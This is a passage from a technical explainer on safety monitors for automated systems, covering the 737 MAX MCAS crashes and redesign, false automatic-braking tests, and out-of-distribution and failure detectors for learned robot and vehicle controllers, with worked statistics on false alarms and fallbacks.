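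The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the crew's report after landing did not mention the cutout switches or the stall warning. The aircraft could have displayed a message that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing's software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore had little evidence that the sensor was at fault.

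The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The two sensors' readings differed by 21° from the takeoff run until the end of the recording. The captain's stall warning shook his control column for most of the flight, and the instruments showed conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. As soon as the flaps were fully retracted, automatic trim pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off, but they had no way of knowing this because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. About two and a half minutes later the flaps came up again, and MCAS resumed.

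Between 6:25 and 6:30 a.m., the flight recorder registered 17 activations in just over four minutes. The captain answered each one with nose-up trim. In one cycle he released the switch for the last time at 6:25:55, and MCAS started again five seconds later. No single activation in this period lasted more than about seven seconds, because he kept interrupting them. Together they amounted to about 77 seconds of nose-down trim, and

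77 × 0.27° ≈ 21°,

more than eight times the 2.5° limit on one activation. For those four minutes the captain managed to undo nearly all of it. Meanwhile the first officer was reading out the checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering air traffic control, and neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

The FAA at first concluded, partly from the previous crew's success, that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work it out and use existing procedures. But that success was only one case, and the next crew had met the same fault and crashed. Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa,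 killing 157 people. False data from one sensor had again activated MCAS. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

### One activation per event

Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, the software switches off MCAS and the related speed-trim function for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage, and an error of 21° is well above that threshold.

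With only two sensors, the software can't take a majority vote, so it withholds the override when they disagree. This is reasonable here because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, which acts only in rare manoeuvres.

For smaller errors, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result. If the previous result is 3°, the right sensor reads a steady 3°, and the left one swings between 1° and 6°, the middle value stays at 3°. This guards against a signal that oscillates without differing enough to trip the 5.5° comparison, which is a milder form of the repeated spikes on Qantas flight 72.

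The second change limits MCAS to one activation for each high-angle event. Using the trim switches now only pauses it, and when the pilot releases them, MCAS can use only what remains of its original allowance. It resets only after the measured angle falls well below the threshold. To activate MCAS, the angle must also rise from low to high after the flaps are up and the pilots are flying by hand. A sensor that reads high continuously from takeoff never produces that rise, so it can't activate MCAS. Machinery reset buttons that respond to a change in position instead of the position itself use the same idea.

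The third change caps how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total. The software compares the stabiliser's position with where it was when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a limit, set so that the pilots still have enough control through the column alone, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. The FAA expects the other changes to prevent this limit from being reached.

MCAS still relies on a single sensor when the electronics detect that the other has failed electrically. Boeing kept MCAS available in this case because the FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, there would be no sensor comparison to catch it, but the new single-activation rule and cap would limit MCAS to one command of at most 2.5°.

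The FAA lifted the grounding order in November 2020, after spending more than 60,000 hours on its review. It was judging changes to an aircraft it had certified, and the Indonesian investigators had called the original design and certification of MCAS inadequate. They criticized the limits on MCAS as well as the sensor. A better sensor would have prevented these activations, but a software limit on repeated movement protects against false readings from any cause.

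### What a second costs

A longer confirmation time would have made the Tempe crash worse, because the hazard was real and the software already had too little time. On Lion Air 610, it would only have postponed the first activation, because the false reading lasted the whole flight. MCAS waited five seconds between activations, but it did not use that time to check the other sensor or account for the captain's repeated reversals of its commands.

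The same delay can be harmless in one system and disastrous in another. While Uber's software held back the brakes for one second, the car travelled about 19 m. The redesigned 737 MAX has a new monitor through which its two flight control computers check each other's trim commands. It acts when they have disagreed for a total of one second, as measured by an up-down counter. At MCAS's trim rate, the stabiliser moves only 0.27° in that time. Boeing could accept this delay to filter out brief disagreements because the stabiliser moves slowly and the pilots can reverse its movement.

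### Testing brakes for false alarms

When the NTSB published its Tempe report in 2019, the United States had no mandatory standard for automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued one in 2024. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires new cars to brake for other vehicles and for pedestrians. It also includes two tests in which they must not brake. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. A car fails either test if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. As issued, the rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

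The regulator already knew that needless braking was a problem on the road. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking at highway speeds while driver-assistance features were on. Some drivers said it happened several times on one trip. Complaints can't show how often this happens, because many drivers never file one and some may misjudge why the car braked.

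Two staged scenes can't establish how often a car brakes falsely either. They can expose a car that reliably mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle, but not one that brakes for nothing once in 100,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that false braking is rarer than that, a manufacturer would have to record about 300,000 miles of representative driving with none.

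## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs inside a control loop, 2018 to 2026

Uber's designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and test driving cannot cover every situation that designers leave out. Researchers therefore add a detector that compares each new input with the controller's training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The detector has to work while the machine is moving, often many times a second, and its alarm is useful only if the machine can do something better than continue.

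The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for an out-of-distribution detector. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, warn that classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. A network trained to recognize only cars and pedestrians has to split 100% of its confidence between those two labels, even when the camera shows a deer.

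### Scoring unfamiliarity

One common score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the same images as the controller, so it learns to rebuild those well. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image probably contains something the training images lacked. The score is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Every pixel counts equally, so a large, harmless billboard can raise the score more than a distant child, who covers fewer pixels.

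Other detectors measure distance in a network's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes from an image. One method trains a network to place the features of familiar images close to a central point. A new image's score is the squared distance of its features from that point.

A third approach is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Suppose three networks estimate the distance to the car ahead. On a familiar road they might give 29, 30 and 31 m, because the training data led them all to the same answer. In thick snow they might give 12, 30 and 55 m, because nothing in the data determined the answer. But networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. They can also disagree when nothing is wrong, since some models choose at random among several good options. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026)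 points out that the actions of some robot policies vary greatly from one moment to the next for this reason. If a robot arm can pass a cup on either side, its sampled actions may differ even in a familiar scene.

### From a score to a p-value

None of these scores has a natural scale, so a score of 340 means nothing until one knows what familiar images usually score. Conformal prediction supplies the scale with calibration images, which are familiar images that engineers kept out of the training set. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high:

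p = (calibration images with at least the new image's score) / (all calibration images).

If 20 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, p is 1%. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A rule that raises an alarm when p is below 1% therefore gives false alarms on about 1% of familiar images. This holds even if the score cannot distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

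At 20 images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every five seconds on average. Lowering the limit reduces false alarms only up to a point, because with 2,000 calibration images the smallest p-value above zero is 0.05%.

### Combining images over time

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined several p-values into a martingale, which works like the running total of a fair bet. Cao and colleagues later bet against a safety certificate in much the same way. In the simplest version, the total M starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by

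ε × p^(ε − 1), with ε between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies M by a factor of 0.5/√p. A p-value of 25% leaves M unchanged, 100% halves it, and 1% multiplies it by five. The factor averages exactly 1 over all the p-values that familiar images produce, so M isn't expected to grow. Cai and Koutsoukos averaged M over all values of ε to avoid picking one.

Suppose the detector multiplies the factors for the latest ten images. If one image has a p-value of 1% and the other nine have 50%, then

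M = 5 × 0.707⁹ ≈ 0.22.

If all ten have a p-value of 1%, M is 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. A reflection in a single image therefore has almost no effect, while a scene that stays unfamiliar triggers the alarm within about half a second at 20 images a second.

Combining images removes flicker because the familiar images outweigh the odd one, but a lasting unfamiliar scene has no familiar images. If a network trained on clear days is used in fog, the thousandth foggy image is as new to it as the first. More images give stronger evidence that the scene is unfamiliar, but they don't help the network find a car in the fog. Schiaparelli's gyroscope readings were also real, and waiting longer would not have enabled its software to handle them.

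The betting argument requires independent p-values, but successive camera images are nearly identical, so one harmless oddity can cause a run of low p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos limited this problem in their feature-distance detector by using a short sliding window. Their autoencoder version instead reconstructed each image several times with random variations, combined the resulting p-values, and fed the result into a CUSUM counter. Ten bad reconstructions of one odd image are much weaker evidence than ten odd images, and this version reacted more strongly to a harmless speed-limit sign.

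### Rain in a driving simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped car about 100 m ahead. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images. It was trained on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100, and its average error on similar images was 0.56 m. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 m and the car hit the stopped car. The rain affected only the images, not the tyres' grip, so the wrong distance estimates caused the collision. A safety filter with a fixed allowance for measurement error would have had to allow for about 20 times the usual error.

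The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of the 200 test runs and exceeded it in 92. Depending on the settings, the detectors gave false alarms in zero to two of the 108 runs and caught all 92 of the others. On average, the alarm came 12 to 21 images, or 0.6 to 1 second, after the rain passed 20. Some delay was unavoidable because the rain increased gradually, so the first images past the limit looked much like the last ones before it.

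These were good results for 2020, but the 108 familiar runs amount to only about 13 minutes of driving if each lasted around seven seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos also stopped each run at the first alarm, so the tests don't show whether the car could still have avoided a collision. At 100 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 55 m to stop. If it first sees the obstacle at 100 m, it has 45 m, or 1.6 seconds, before it must brake. If the unfamiliar rain began when the car first saw the obstacle, a one-second detection delay would use more than half of that time.

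A new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. The feature-distance detector took about 2 milliseconds per image. The autoencoder version took 75 milliseconds with 20 reconstructions, so it could keep up only with fewer reconstructions.

### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar inputs made up a large part of these tests, but they are usually rare in operation. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is out-of-distribution, and a detector catches 95% of those and gives false alarms on 5% of the rest. In a million images,

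- 100 are out-of-distribution, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 49,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are correct. Catching every unfamiliar image would barely raise that share. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.01%.

Combining images can reduce false alarms if the errors are independent. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when it flags at least five images in a group of ten. The chance of a false alarm for a familiar group falls to about 0.006%, and the detector still catches almost every unfamiliar group. If 1 group in 10,000 is unfamiliar, about 61% of the alarms are correct. But if false alarms come from things like road signs that stay in view for all ten images, grouping barely helps, and only about 0.2% of the alarms are correct.

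Designers can also set the false-alarm rate for a whole run instead of for each image. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score from each calibration run and sets the threshold so that 90% of those scores lie below it. About 10% of similar runs then raise an alarm, however many checks each run contains. This doesn't solve the base-rate problem, though. If 1 run in 1,000 fails and the detector catches every failure, only about 1% of its alarms correspond to real failures.

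### Unfamiliar input or predicted harm

Researchers disagree about whether unfamiliarity is the right thing to detect. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents software for designing and comparing detectors, argues that a system must at least recognise unfamiliar inputs to be safe in all situations, because the network's answers to them are unreliable even when its confidence score is high. An unfamiliarity detector also needs no examples of failures, which are scarce for a new machine. The case for detecting unfamiliarity is strongest for objects outside every category the network was trained to recognise. If a network has no label for deer, any label it gives a deer is wrong, so rejecting the answer is never a mistake.

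Cai and Koutsoukos's second experiment supports this approach. They painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a network that steered a car directly from camera images. Their detector raised the alarm in all 105 runs. The car crashed in 69 of them, and Cai and Koutsoukos left open how to distinguish those runs from the other 36 using only the images.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should look for the network's errors, for which unfamiliarity is only a proxy. They tested a network on images at four increasing levels of brightness, and its accuracy was 94%, 80%, 55% and 38%. There is no obvious level at which the images become out-of-distribution. If a designer sets the threshold at the second level, even a perfect detector of out-of-distribution images discards four correct answers at that level for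 every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images on 27 test sets with two networks. The detector missed the errors that the networks made on familiar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new categories, it missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the tests. It generally did worse on altered images and deliberate attacks.

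A detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a far larger share of errors in operation. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a network is wrong on every unfamiliar image and on 1% of familiar ones. About 99% of its errors are then on familiar images, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) therefore evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong answers and accept right ones, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

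Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that the monitor should consider how an error affects the whole system. For example, a delivery drone is much more likely to collide with something if it fails to detect a nearby tree than if it fails to detect an unfamiliar kind of bird far away. The drone may also stay safe despite an occasional missed detection but not a long run of them, such as when it flies at night with a vision network trained on daytime images. Zheng and colleagues also favour judging the whole system, because a model's good benchmark results don't establish that the machine will fail safely in new conditions.

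Sinha and colleagues set out a research agenda and did not test a monitor. The main difficulty with their approach is that the program predicting harm usually learns from data too. If its training data contained no trees, it may rate a nearby tree as harmless. A designer can reduce this risk by overriding the controller both when the program predicts harm and when the situation is too unfamiliar to trust the prediction.

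### Taxiing at the wrong time of day

In an aircraft-taxiing demonstration, engineers based some decisions on how unfamiliar the input was and others on predicted harm. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images to guide the steering. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a Boeing network for the same task, with a camera on the right wing and a requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the line.

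*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes runs that used deliberately poorly trained networks. One network learned only from afternoon images and then had to guide the aircraft at noon. Another learned only from morning images and ran at 4 p.m. Collins Aerospace, which led the project, calls this kind of fault a simulated defect.

Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using the neural network. The first added up velocity measurements from GPS, the second looked for the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third used acceleration measurements. The software chose the estimate with the least uncertainty and told the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft made fewer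 unnecessary stops on the runway.

A fourth monitor scored how closely the camera images resembled the training data. The software slowed or stopped the aircraft when it was too far from the line or about to be. It used the familiarity score to decide whether the network could resume after an intervention, not whether to stop the aircraft, so an aircraft following the line correctly in unfamiliar light could keep going.

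According to Cofer, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both runs. The demonstration shows that the design can work against a known defect, but two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Cofer does not report a false alarm rate.

### A humanoid robot that switches on either signal

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, built a monitor that responds to both predicted harm and unfamiliarity. It was built for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, controlled by a walking policy. A fallback balancing policy tries to bring the robot to a standstill, and a network predicts whether it could succeed within three seconds. If the prediction is bad or too uncertain, the monitor switches to the fallback, which keeps control until the robot is standing still.

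Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty by training a second network to imitate the first. The two networks' outputs match on familiar states and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. In tests on two simpler systems, this method worked at least as well as training several networks and took less computing.

They also reduced the number of unfamiliar states by using another learned policy during training to push the simulated robot into new states from which it might still recover. After 30 rounds, the monitor identified 89% of the recoverable states in a test with hard pushes, up from 67%. This reduces needless overrides, because the monitor treats any state it cannot classify confidently as unrecoverable.

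Feng and colleagues simulated 4,096 walks at each push strength. They tested a healthy walking policy and a degraded one with severe sensor noise and blackouts.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.10 s | 0.63% | 0.44% | 2.8% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.21% | 8.94% | 20.2% |
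| Degraded | None | 35.01% | 10.55% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.75% | 20.75% | 94.8% |

The monitor raised no false alarms on the healthy policy when nobody pushed the robot or when pushes lasted at most 0.05 seconds. With pushes of up to 0.10 seconds, overrides were more than four times as common as falls were without the monitor, so at least three-quarters of the overrides were probably unnecessary. With pushes of up to 0.30 seconds, at least 40% were probably unnecessary. An unnecessary override does little harm here, because the robot only stops walking.

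The monitor predicted every fall of the healthy policy in advance, but under the hardest pushes the fallback prevented only about a quarter of them. Under those pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between the monitor predicting failure with high confidence and the robot's torso hitting the ground. The switch to the balancing policy has a much lower threshold, so the 0.58 seconds is the time left for a last measure, such as bracing for the fall, not the time the fallback had to restore balance.

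These results come from simulation. Feng and colleagues also ran the monitor on a real G1, but they report no failure rates for those runs. They add that the monitor's outputs are uncalibrated, so its thresholds don't correspond to measured probabilities.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

Other recent detectors predict whether a robot arm will fail at its task. One of them, SAFE, uses a small network to turn the internal features of a vision-language-action model into a risk score at each step. Engineers set the alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. The threshold changes during a run because the normal score does too.

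This calibration is reliable only if the robot later works in similar conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) expanded SAFE's training and calibration data with runs that had extra objects on the tabletop and reworded instructions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

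| Robot policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The additional runs helped in every case. Yet on the real arm with π0, predicting failure every time scored 0.73, higher than either detector. It scored that high because many of the runs failed, about 58% as the score implies. The figures are averages over nine thresholds, so a detector with one well-chosen threshold might do better.

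*VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. As with one-of-two voting, this can catch more failures than either score alone but also gives more false alarms. The thresholds stay constant because time-varying thresholds don't suit tasks of very different lengths, such as those in its real-robot tests. The competing methods in those tests needed 32 samples and were too slow to run live, so the comparison used recorded runs.

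A detector also has to raise its alarm at the right time. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares each alarm with the time at which the failure began. It marks when a robot recovered from a deviation and finished its task, so a test can distinguish a passing mistake from a lasting one. Average detection time can be misleading by itself because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* notes, a useless detector that instantly flags every run would score very well on it.

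### Choosing a response

A machine has to do something after an alarm, even if that is only to continue. Five common responses work in different conditions.

| Response | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | The oddity is brief or can't affect the task | The machine may ignore a real hazard |
| Slow down | Lower speed makes the machine safer | An aircraft in flight can slow only so far before it stalls |
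| Use another sensor | The unfamiliar condition affects only one kind of sensor | The other sensor may be less accurate |
| Ask a person | The machine can wait safely for an answer | People respond slowly and stop paying attention |
| Switch to a fallback | The fallback doesn't need the unfamiliar input | A needless switch interrupts the task |

Slowing down is often a good first step because a false alarm then does little harm. If processing delays are ignored, a robot vehicle that travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and sees something unfamiliar 4 m ahead has 1 second to decide whether to stop. If it immediately slows to 1 m/s, it covers 1.5 m during that second. It then needs only 0.5 m to stop, so it can travel another 2 m at 1 m/s before it must brake. That takes 2 seconds, so it has 3 seconds in total to decide.

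Even 3 seconds may not be enough time to ask a person, especially one who is looking away, as the operator in the Uber crash was. Asking works better for a robot arm in a home, which can leave an unfamiliar object alone until someone answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such a robot decline to handle unfamiliar objects so that it doesn't drop and damage them.

A machine can also avoid some unfamiliar situations, so that it needs its fallback less often. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data about how it will respond.

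### When the fallback reads the same input

Switching controllers doesn't help if both depend on the input that caused the problem. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation, rain caused errors in a neural network's camera-based estimate of the distance to the car ahead. A simpler, fully verified braking program would also have caused a collision if it had used the same estimate. A fallback that brakes fully regardless of the camera input would avoid this error, provided it starts in time and stopping is safe.

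Two controllers that share an input can fail from a common cause, just as a plant's voting channels can. Sinha and colleagues therefore say that a fallback may have to rely on redundancy or other sources of information. They also warn that the fallback can create new hazards, such as when a drone with limited sensing lands on a busy road.

The detector can also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. If it reads the controller's internal features, it may miss anything those features leave out. A separate detector is often a neural network too, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the detector's own error may change on unfamiliar inputs. They also recommend studying attacks that could deceive the controller and the detector together.

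The taxiing aircraft had several independent sources, each with limits. Its conventional vision monitor used camera images, so fog could make both it and the neural network fail. GPS doesn't need a clear view of the ground, but it can lose its signal. The monitor based on acceleration needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² takes about 17 seconds to add up to 1.5 m, the most that Boeing's requirement allows. The aircraft has to stop or find a better source before then.
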